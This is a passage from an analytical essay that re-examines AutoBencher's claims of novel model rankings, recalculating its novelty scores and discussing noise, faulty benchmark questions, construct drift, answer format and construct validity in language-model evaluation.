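| Gemini Pro, Permian extinction | 7 | 14 | 5 |
| Claude 2.0, Permian extinction | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, secret societies | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| OpenChat-3.5, Fordism | 8 | 1 | 7 |

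Gemini Pro's fall on Fordism is the only change that clearly reappeared. On the Permian extinction, it instead ranked two places above its usual position. The other models returned to within one place of their usual ranks, as one would expect if luck or GPT-4's writing style had caused the changes.

The paper reaches a more favourable conclusion. It reports that the people's questions were also more novel than HumanBench in every subject, by 16% on average. The predicted and actual ranks it lists make it possible to check this:

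| Topic | HumanBench, reported | GPT-4's questions, recalculated | People's questions, reported | People's questions, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret societies | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Fordism | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Permian extinction | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.01 |

The recalculated values use Spearman's coefficient. For Fordism and secret societies, they are fairly close to the reported ones. For the Permian extinction, the listed ranks follow the predictions almost perfectly. No model is more than two places from its predicted rank, and the squared differences add up to only 10, so:

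novelty = 6 × 10 / (17 × 288) ≈ 0.01

The reported 0.39 ± 0.06 is identical to the figure for GPT-4's questions on the same topic. The match may be a copying mistake, or the ranks may come from a different run than the score.

The average gain depends heavily on the value for the Permian extinction. The reported gains over HumanBench are 0.12, 0.21 and 0.17, which average just under 0.17. If the Permian value is 0.01, the third gain becomes a loss of 0.21 and the average falls to 0.04. Recalculating the values for all three topics gives an average of 0.03. Kendall's coefficient gives an average gain of 0.15, close to the published figure, but its values for the three topics (0.29, 0.49 and 0.06) match the reported ones poorly. With either coefficient, the ranking on the Permian extinction was almost entirely predictable.

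The difficulty of the topics also depended on who wrote the questions. The average gain in difficulty was 0.226 with GPT-4's questions but only 0.036 with people's, although the latter rises to about 0.11 with the easier science baseline implied by the paper's own list of accuracies. On Fordism, the best model answered 87% of people's questions correctly, compared with 67% of GPT-4's. People's questions separated the models better on two of the three topics, and novelty fell on both, as one would expect if some of the original novelty was noise. On secret societies, however, separability also fell, so noise can't be the whole explanation.

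A more direct test is whether the two sets of questions on a topic produce the same unusual ranking. If a topic exposes real gaps in knowledge, its two rankings should resemble each other more than they resemble the usual one. The table gives Spearman's coefficient for each comparison:

| Topic | GPT-4's questions and usual ranks | People's questions and usual ranks | GPT-4's questions and people's questions |
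|---|---|---|---|
| Secret societies | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Fordism | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Permian extinction | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.79 |

Fordism is the only topic that passes, and it passes only because Gemini Pro is included. Without Gemini Pro, the model ranking on GPT-4's Fordism questions correlates at 0.72 with the ranking on questions written by people and at 0.73 with the usual ranking.

For the other two topics, who wrote the questions seems to affect the model rankings more than the subject does. The rankings from GPT-4's questions on these two unrelated subjects correlate at 0.91, higher than either correlates with the ranking from human-written questions on the same subject. Noise from short tests lowers all of these correlations, but it doesn't explain why the rankings on two unrelated subjects agree so closely.

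Gemini Pro's weakness on Fordism is still a plausible discovery after the replication. It appeared with two different question writers, and a model would not often place fifteenth twice by luck alone. But both writers used Wikipedia, and each probably wrote no more than about 50 questions. Establishing the size of the gap would take a larger test.

### Faulty questions

A wrong or unclear question can also change a ranking, and generating more questions of the same kind doesn't help. *AutoBencher* compares its 5% error rate with rates of 1% to 5% in human-made datasets. Its history and science questions had error rates of about 7%, which would mean three errors in a 43-question test. One correct answer was enough to change a model's rank on questions about secret societies.

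The actual share of faulty questions may be higher. For history, economics and science, reviewers mainly checked the answers against a paragraph that GPT-4 had selected from the article. This catches answers that the article doesn't support, but it can miss questions with several good answers. For example, one history question asks who was assassinated in 1963 and expects the answer John F. Kennedy, but the civil rights leader Medgar Evers was also assassinated that year. A reviewer who saw only a paragraph about Kennedy might well have approved the question.

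AutoBencher's search could also favour topics with more answer-key errors. If models know 70% of the answers on a topic but the answer key is wrong for a tenth of the questions, they will score about 63%. Because the search selects for low accuracy, it ranks the faulty topic as harder. The error rate in a general sample of questions could then be lower than the rate on the selected topic.

Faulty questions can greatly affect a ranking. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score on GSM8K before other researchers corrected the benchmark, and the second-highest afterwards. A novelty score based on the original ranking would have counted the model's low position as a striking discovery.

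Marking errors can affect one model much more than another. In one GSM8K question, the automatic marker accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", which penalised models that copied the price format in the question. Of the first 100 GSM8K questions the researchers examined, about 30 were invalid, nearly all because of marking problems. AutoBencher uses GPT-4 to compare answers, so it should avoid many format-related marking errors but may make others.

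A model can score higher on a faulty question because it misunderstood it. The safety benchmark AIR-Bench includes a request in Australian slang for a story that stereotypes a South Asian "bird", meaning a woman. Models that understood the word wrote about a scheming woman, while some others wrote a harmless story about an actual bird and got a better safety score.

Truong and colleagues look for such questions in the pattern of models' right and wrong answers. If a test measures a single ability, models that answer one question correctly should be more likely to answer the others correctly. Their method flags questions that break this rule, such as those that weak models get right and strong models get wrong. Experts then reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark where the method worked best, they found flaws in 84% of these questions.

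This is a problem for anyone searching for novelty, because unexpected successes by weak models also make a dataset novel. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that valid questions can break the rule if a test measures several abilities. They show that two questions will usually still be positively correlated if the abilities are positively correlated and more ability never makes a question harder. The correlation can become negative when an ability helps with one question and hurts on another, as memorizing quotations does in Memo Trap. Automatically deleting every suspicious question could therefore remove a real discovery along with the errors.

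The method is more useful within the new dataset. If Gemini Pro knew little about Fordism, it should have missed questions across the whole topic, and models that did well on one half of the questions should have done well on the other. If a few faulty questions caused its low rank, its rank should rise when reviewers remove them. Seventeen models are few for this method, though. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because the flags are more accurate with a larger and more varied pool.

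### Checking an unexpected ranking

The first check is to score the models on new questions that were not used to choose the topic. The test would need about 370 questions for Gemini Pro's gap of about ten percentage points on Fordism to equal three standard errors. AutoBencher already produces datasets of this size, so the check requires little more than reporting every rank and novelty score from the final dataset.

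Each rank should also come with an interval. Researchers can estimate it by repeatedly sampling the questions with replacement and recording each model's rank in each sample. If Gemini Pro's interval on Fordism ran from sixth to sixteenth place, readers would know not to treat fifteenth place as an established weakness. Xu and colleagues use 80% intervals and group models whose intervals overlap at a common rank, so that small differences in score don't look like clear differences in ability.

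The novelty score should be compared with the scores that noise alone would produce. One way is to treat the predicted accuracies as the models' true accuracies, simulate their answers to the same number of questions, then rerun the regression and recalculate novelty. A thousand repetitions would show what scores to expect from a dataset with no new pattern. The simulation should make some questions harder than others for all models, because independent errors would set the baseline too high. A novelty of 0.4 would suggest a new pattern if the simulated datasets rarely exceeded 0.2, but not if half of them reached 0.4.

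A replication should use at least two new writers who don't know the original ranking and who work from different sources. If only one model did unexpectedly badly, the most informative result is whether it does unexpectedly badly again on each writer's questions. Reviewers should also read the questions that this model missed and its rivals answered correctly, because the discovery depends on them.

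## How generated tests drift from the capability they are meant to measure

AutoBencher's economics result comes from questions about Fordism, and its history result from questions about secret societies. A model's rank on either set is only indirect evidence of its knowledge of the larger subject. Construct drift is the gap between what a test measures and what its builders wanted it to measure, which develops as a system generates and selects the test. The choice of topic within a subject, of questions on that topic, and of question format can each widen the gap. Tests that have drifted will often rank models unexpectedly, so a search for novelty may select them.

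### From a subject to one topic

HumanBench's economics questions come from four MMLU subjects: high school microeconomics, high school macroeconomics, econometrics and marketing. Fordism belongs as much to industrial history as to any of these. The mismatch is larger in science. The seven prior datasets cover physics, chemistry, biology and astronomy, but none is about geology or fossils, the fields most relevant to the Permian extinction. An unexpected ranking on that topic might only mean that knowledge of physics poorly predicts knowledge of fossils, which would be useful to know but would not reveal a hidden weakness in science as a whole.

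A representative test of economics would sample many topics, but in the review by Bean and colleagues, only 17.1% of benchmarks drew any of their questions at random from a defined range of tasks. AutoBencher moves further from a representative sample because it uses the models' scores to choose a topic. Suppose two models know economics equally well overall, but the gap between them varies across topics with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Among 20 topics, the first model would lead by about 9 points on the one that favours it most. That lead would be real and would persist in a larger test on the same topic, but it would not be a difference in overall knowledge of economics.

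Changing the mix of questions can change model rankings even when a test still covers many subjects. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) built tests of 1,000 questions in four ways: at random, by subject category, and in the proportions found in two evaluations, MixEval and Chatbot Arena. Over 100 simulations, the different mixes changed models' scores and ranks, reversed some pairwise comparisons, and changed which model a user would have selected.

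*CoEval* treats changes in model rankings between domains as differences in skill. It generated 25 questions from each of four one-line descriptions, covering math word problems, code explanation, clinical reasoning and legal analysis, and tested six models. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku each ranged from first to fifth place. *CoEval* concludes that the model with the best combined score was the right choice in only one of the four domains. But with 25 questions, the standard error of an accuracy score can be as high as 10 percentage points, so chance could have caused much of the reordering. A larger test would reduce this noise, but it wouldn't show that questions generated from a one-line description represent legal analysis as lawyers practise it.

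### From a topic to its questions

*AutoBencher* prints three randomly drawn questions for each of several topics. Some of them require different knowledge from what the topic's name suggests:

| Topic | The question | Expected answer | Knowledge required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret societies | Who was assassinated in 1963? | John F. Kennedy | General history |
| Secret societies | Which university employed a historian who defined secret societies in three parts? | University of Idaho | A scholar's workplace |
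| Fordism | What is now more important than manufacturing? | Service industries | The modern economy |
| Environmental science | How did Mesopotamian law address deforestation? | The first legislation limiting it | Ancient history |
| Probability | What is the chance of rolling a 1 and then flipping tails? | 0.08333 | Independent events |

The probability dataset is supposed to cover dependent events, in which the first outcome changes the chances of the second, as when you draw two cards without returning the first to the deck. (The first version of *AutoBencher* calls the topic just the probability of two events.) But all three printed questions are about independent events. One, whose answer is 1, asks for the chance of picking an odd number from a set of odd numbers and then an even number from a set of even numbers. If only a third of the dataset were about independent events, three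 random questions would all be about them less than 4% of the time. The dataset therefore probably contains many questions about independent events, which are easier.

The evidence of drift is weaker for the knowledge datasets. The paper prints 18 questions on six history, economics and science topics, and only the one about Kennedy is clearly off topic. One in 18 is compatible with a true share of off-topic questions from about 0.1% to 27%. Several other questions are on topic but depend on details of one article, such as a scholar's university.

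AutoBencher's method helps explain both problems. GPT-4 writes questions from whatever articles the Wikipedia search returns, and AutoBencher then checks whether the answer shares words with those articles. This check helps catch invented answers, but a question about anything in the articles can pass, even if it has little to do with the topic.

Some questions also require guessing which point the article makes. One asks for the major advantage of Fordism for industrial production, and the expected answer is that factories needed fewer workers. An economic historian might reasonably say lower prices or faster production. People who wrote questions on the same topics were instructed to list as many correct responses as possible for open-ended questions. GPT-4's printed answers give only one, so a model's score may depend partly on how closely its answer matches Wikipedia's account of Fordism.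 The wording of a question can also affect the score, as *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* found with rephrased requests.

### From an important topic to unimportant details

AutoBencher judges salience by the number of views a Wikipedia article has. Page views are some evidence that people care about the subject, but not that they care about every fact in the article. Few of the many people who have read about the Permian extinction need to know the ratio of carbon isotopes in buried organic matter.

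The search makes this problem worse because it selects for low accuracy. Suppose the best model knows 90% of the central facts in an article and 30% of the minor ones. A test split equally between the two has a difficulty of 0.40, and a test of only minor facts has a difficulty of 0.70. AutoBencher selects topics instead of individual questions, so it would tend to favour articles full of minor facts. Once a topic has passed the salience filter, the objective does not favour important questions over trivial ones.

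To check the importance of individual questions, the researchers hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers rated economics questions only:

| Economics questions | Average importance | Share with no importance |
|---|---|---|
| AutoBencher | 2.11 | 10% |
| MMLU | 1.87 | 2% |

The instructions describe a scale from 1 to 5, but the published shares of each rating produce these averages only if the scale runs from 0 to 4. On the 1 to 5 scale, the averages would be 3.11 and 2.87, both close to 3, which is labeled "medium importance".

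AutoBencher's questions were slightly more important on average but five times as likely to have no importance. Without those questions, the averages would be 2.34 for AutoBencher and 1.91 for MMLU. The generated dataset seems to contain more questions at both extremes of importance. In a 50-question test, 10% is five questions, enough to move a model several places in a close ranking.

The instructions probably favoured AutoBencher in this comparison. They defined low importance to include questions that matter "only academically", and MMLU consists of questions on academic subjects. Their examples rate a question about the usual name for a rise in consumer prices as low in importance and one about the first approved COVID-19 vaccine as critical. Someone who wants to measure knowledge of economics might well reverse those ratings. The higher average shows that the generated questions seemed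 more relevant to everyday life, not that they measure economics better.

### From multiple choice to free response

Because MMLU is multiple-choice and AutoBencher's questions are free-response, any change in model rankings between them could come from the new topic, the new format or both.

Lucky guesses don't explain rank changes on their own. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, its expected accuracy is:

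k + (1 − k)/4

On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 70%, and one that knows 55% would score about 66%. Without options they would score 60% and 55%, so their order would stay the same. The format changes the order only if it affects some models more than others. For example, if the marker rejected a tenth of the first model's correct written answers because they were vague, that model would score 54% and fall behind the second.

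The published ranks contain some signs of such an effect. Each model answered six free-response sets, three by GPT-4 and three by people. Two models ranked above their usual place on all six, and one ranked below it on all six. The table gives ranks in the order history, economics, science:

| Model | Usual ranks on MMLU | GPT-4's questions | People's questions | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
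| Alpaca-7B | 16, 16, 17 | 8, 13, 11 | 12, 9, 15 | 5.0 places up |
| OpenAGI-7B | 9, 10, 10 | 5, 9, 4 | 6, 4, 9 | 3.5 places up |
| Zephyr-7B | 10, 9, 9 | 11, 14, 13 | 11, 12, 10 | 2.5 places down |
| Gemini Pro | 6, 6, 7 | 16, 15, 14 | 8, 15, 5 | 5.8 places down |

OpenAGI-7B probably doesn't know unusually much about secret societies, Fordism and a mass extinction. A model that does better on open questions than on multiple choice would produce the same pattern. Alpaca-7B is weaker evidence, because a model near the bottom of a ranking can hardly move except up. Chance could also explain the other two. The two sets on each topic share the same MMLU baseline, so the six changes are not independent.

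The free-response format alone doesn't explain Gemini Pro's low ranks. All six question sets were free-response, but its rank fell far on all three written by GPT-4 and on only one of the three written by people.

Other researchers have found that the details of marking can greatly change how models rank. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, two cybersecurity benchmarks that both ask models to score the severity of software vulnerabilities and to identify attackers. The two benchmarks ranked the same 10 models very differently, with a Kendall's coefficient of 0.29 for vulnerabilities and 0.24 for attackers. If the two versions of either task were compared directly, the novelty would be above 0.7, although both versions are meant to measure the same capability. The benchmarks differ in how they extract an answer from a response, how they treat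 alternative names for an attacker, and how they calculate the score. These reversals occurred despite a strong general factor, with one component explaining 95.25% of the variation in the study's table of scores.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found a similar problem when it compared its rankings with those of HELM, a large public evaluation project. The average rank correlation was 0.25 on four free-response benchmarks that required an exact match, and 0.74 on ten others. The study attributes the difference to worked examples, which HELM's prompts included and its own did not. But these averages are very rough, because the comparison covered only three models, and Spearman's coefficient for three models without ties can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1. AutoBencher should also suffer less from this problem, because GPT-4 marks the answers to its questions.

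Safety tests are also sensitive to these choices. *SafetyRepro* (2026) compared three models while changing settings such as the prompt template, the number of examples and the scoring rule. On every benchmark it tested, changing the settings alone could reverse the ranking of two models. On three of four benchmarks with free-form answers, the settings explained at least as much of the variation as the choice of model did.

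The ranks of models in the middle of a ranking change especially easily. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), one finance model's rank varied over nine positions across evaluation conditions, while Gemma-2-IT stayed within three places near the safe end. OpenAGI-7B and Zephyr-7B usually rank near the middle of AutoBencher's pool.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Models also differ in how much they have been trained on a type of task. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from contamination. A developer may train a model on many multiple-choice questions without including any from the test. This is legitimate, but it makes scores harder to compare, because one model family may look more capable than another only because it had more training on that type of task.

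In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) removed much of this difference by giving every model the same extra training for a benchmark before testing it. They describe the result as a model's potential, rather than its performance as released.

The rankings then agreed much more closely. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* reports that, across 24 benchmarks and 61 models, the average Kendall's coefficient between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. If no models tie, the average share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in opposite orders fell from 24% to 12%. The average novelty from a direct comparison would also halve, from 0.48 to 0.24, so much of the disagreement that a search for novelty rewards may come from unequal preparation.

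Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found a similar effect with a different method. They trained each model on a single question with a known answer, then on the benchmark's other questions without answers, rewarding the responses that most of the model's own attempts agreed on. Before this training, models ranked very differently on GSM8K and MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test. Afterwards the rankings were much closer. Rankings on GSM8K and GSM-plus-mini, which have similar formats, agreed both before and after training. This suggests that format caused much of the original disagreement between GSM8K and MathQA.

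In the published results, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that developers had trained further for reasoning scored an average of 27 percentage points above the original. After Wang and Heckel's training, this gap nearly disappeared. DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept an advantage, so the training didn't make all models score the same.

However, equal preparation is hard to define. Wang and Heckel trained one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four mathematics datasets, and its accuracy on the MATH500 test varied by more than 16% depending on the dataset. So a ranking after training still depends on the choice of training data. For example, MMLU is meant to test knowledge, but its official training questions mostly test reading comprehension.

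Closer agreement also doesn't prove that the rankings measure the capabilities named in the benchmarks. The average of 0.76 includes benchmarks on different subjects, so the training may mainly reveal a general capability that all of these benchmarks test. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that testing models without extra training is still useful for finding out how they perform now, which is what a user who won't train a model further needs to know.

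Researchers could apply this idea to AutoBencher to separate knowledge from practice with the question format. They would train every model on a few hundred open questions in GPT-4's style about unrelated topics, then test the models on Fordism. The training would teach the format without teaching much about Fordism. If a model's rank returned to normal, its original fall reflected the format more than its knowledge of economics. If the fall remained, a lack of knowledge would be the more likely cause. The experiment requires permission to train each model, which developers of closed models may not give. Adding the same worked examples to every prompt would be easier but less thorough.

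### Strong models can write weak tests

GPT-4 was one of the strongest models in AutoBencher's pool, but a model that answers questions well doesn't necessarily write good ones. Zheng and colleagues tested this by having language models design tests in computer science, mathematics, medicine and the understanding of other people's beliefs. The rank correlation between how well models answered questions and how well they designed tests was 0.37, which appears to be based on the six models that wrote questions in every subject. Two unrelated rankings of six models would agree at least that well about a quarter of the time, so the study provides little evidence that stronger models write better tests.

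Zheng and colleagues judged the tests partly by their discrimination, which is high if the models that answer one question correctly also tend to do well on the rest. They compared it with the share of questions that their checks removed as faulty or impossible to score:

| Test designer | Questions removed | Average discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 |
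| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 14.1% | 0.189 |

The correlation between the two columns is −0.62. Zheng and colleagues conclude that many tests seem hard because their questions are ambiguous or invalid. Their explanation is plausible, since an unclear question adds noise to every model's score, but the correlation weakens to −0.15 when GPT-5 mini is excluded.

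This study also treats an unstable ranking as a warning sign, whereas AutoBencher rewards an unexpected one. Discrimination can help reconcile the two views. If a dataset has an unusual ranking and low discrimination, the ranking is likely due to noise or faulty questions. If discrimination is high, the dataset probably measures something consistently, but it could be measuring skill with a format instead of knowledge of the topic.

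Zheng and colleagues tried to prevent drift before any model wrote a question. They took an outline of the subject from an existing benchmark and set quotas for its subfields, question formats and levels of difficulty. After each batch, the program requested more questions wherever there were too few. The designers still produced different mixes of formats, which changed the scoring and the number of questions that passed the checks. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the mix of formats with the results. AutoBencher could use similar quotas within a topic, such as requiring questions on Fordism's production methods, wages, spread and decline.

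### Checking what a novel dataset measures

Psychologists have several ways to check whether a test measures its intended construct, and Bean and colleagues recommend applying them to language models. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks they reviewed came with any evidence of construct validity, and 35.2% included a comparison with results from other benchmarks for similar capabilities.

Content validity is how fully the questions cover the important parts of the construct. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems use numbers easy to work with by hand, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle large ones. A reviewer could check the Fordism dataset by listing what a knowledgeable person should know about the subject and matching each question to an item on the list. Questions that match no item and items with no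 questions would both be signs of drift. Even a perfect result would support only a claim about Fordism, because a claim about economics would need questions on many other topics.

The other two checks use correlations, as in an example from *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025). Scores on two mathematics tests should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and more strongly than either correlates with scores on a geography test (discriminant validity). Without discriminant validity, the tests may measure only a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

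A novel dataset has, by design, poor convergent validity with the prior datasets in its subject. It therefore needs a second test of the same topic, by a different writer and preferably in a different format. The sets that people wrote for AutoBencher's three topics make part of this check possible. If the datasets measure knowledge of their topics, two sets on one topic should rank the models more similarly than two sets on different topics. The published ranks give these values of Spearman's coefficient:

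| Sets compared | Number of pairs | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same topic, different writers | 3 | 0.76 to 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Different topics, same writer | 6 | 0.70 to 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Different topics, different writers | 6 | 0.63 to 0.94 | 0.77 |

On average, the rankings from different writers' questions agreed as well when the topics differed as when they were the same. Without Gemini Pro, the two averages are 0.83 and 0.81, so its unusual results don't explain the lack of a topic effect. The highest correlation, 0.94, is between GPT-4's questions on the Permian extinction and people's questions on Fordism. It may be a coincidence or an error in the published table, but knowledge of either topic is unlikely to explain it.

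With so few models and questions, a small topic effect could have gone unnoticed. Still, these datasets fail the discriminant check, and their rankings are not good evidence that the datasets measure topic knowledge separately from general ability.

Judging by the same numbers, the six sets do seem to share something that MMLU lacks. Their rankings correlate with one another at 0.78 on average and with the usual MMLU rankings at 0.79. But the sets are short, and noise lowers the correlation between two short tests more than between a short test and a long one. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by √(r<sub>1</sub>r<sub>2</sub>), where r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub> are the tests' reliabilities, the shares of score variation that aren't noise. If the reliability is 0.8 for each short set and 1 for MMLU, the corrected values are about 0.98 and 0.88. The 0.8 is only illustrative,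 but any noticeable noise in the short sets would lead to the same conclusion. All six sets use free responses and draw on Wikipedia, so a shared format or source could explain the difference.

Kearns points out another difficulty with such checks: the usual statistical methods can mistake a model's size for a capability. In one earlier study that Kearns discusses, a factor labelled "comprehension" correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which size affects several capabilities, and those capabilities affect benchmark scores, with some error in each score. For a novel dataset, a simpler approach would be to remove the part of each score that size or general capability predicts, then compare what remains. The remaining scores on two tests of Fordism should still correlate, and much more strongly than those on a test of Fordism and a test of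 the Permian extinction.

*AutoBencher* recommends that people confirm unusual patterns before using them to make decisions about model development. It warns that automatic generation can produce strange or insignificant results and shouldn't replace careful human work on datasets. Such a review needs to cover relevance as well as accuracy and importance. The question about the 1963 assassination could pass an answer check and be rated highly for importance but still tell us nothing about a model's knowledge of secret societies.
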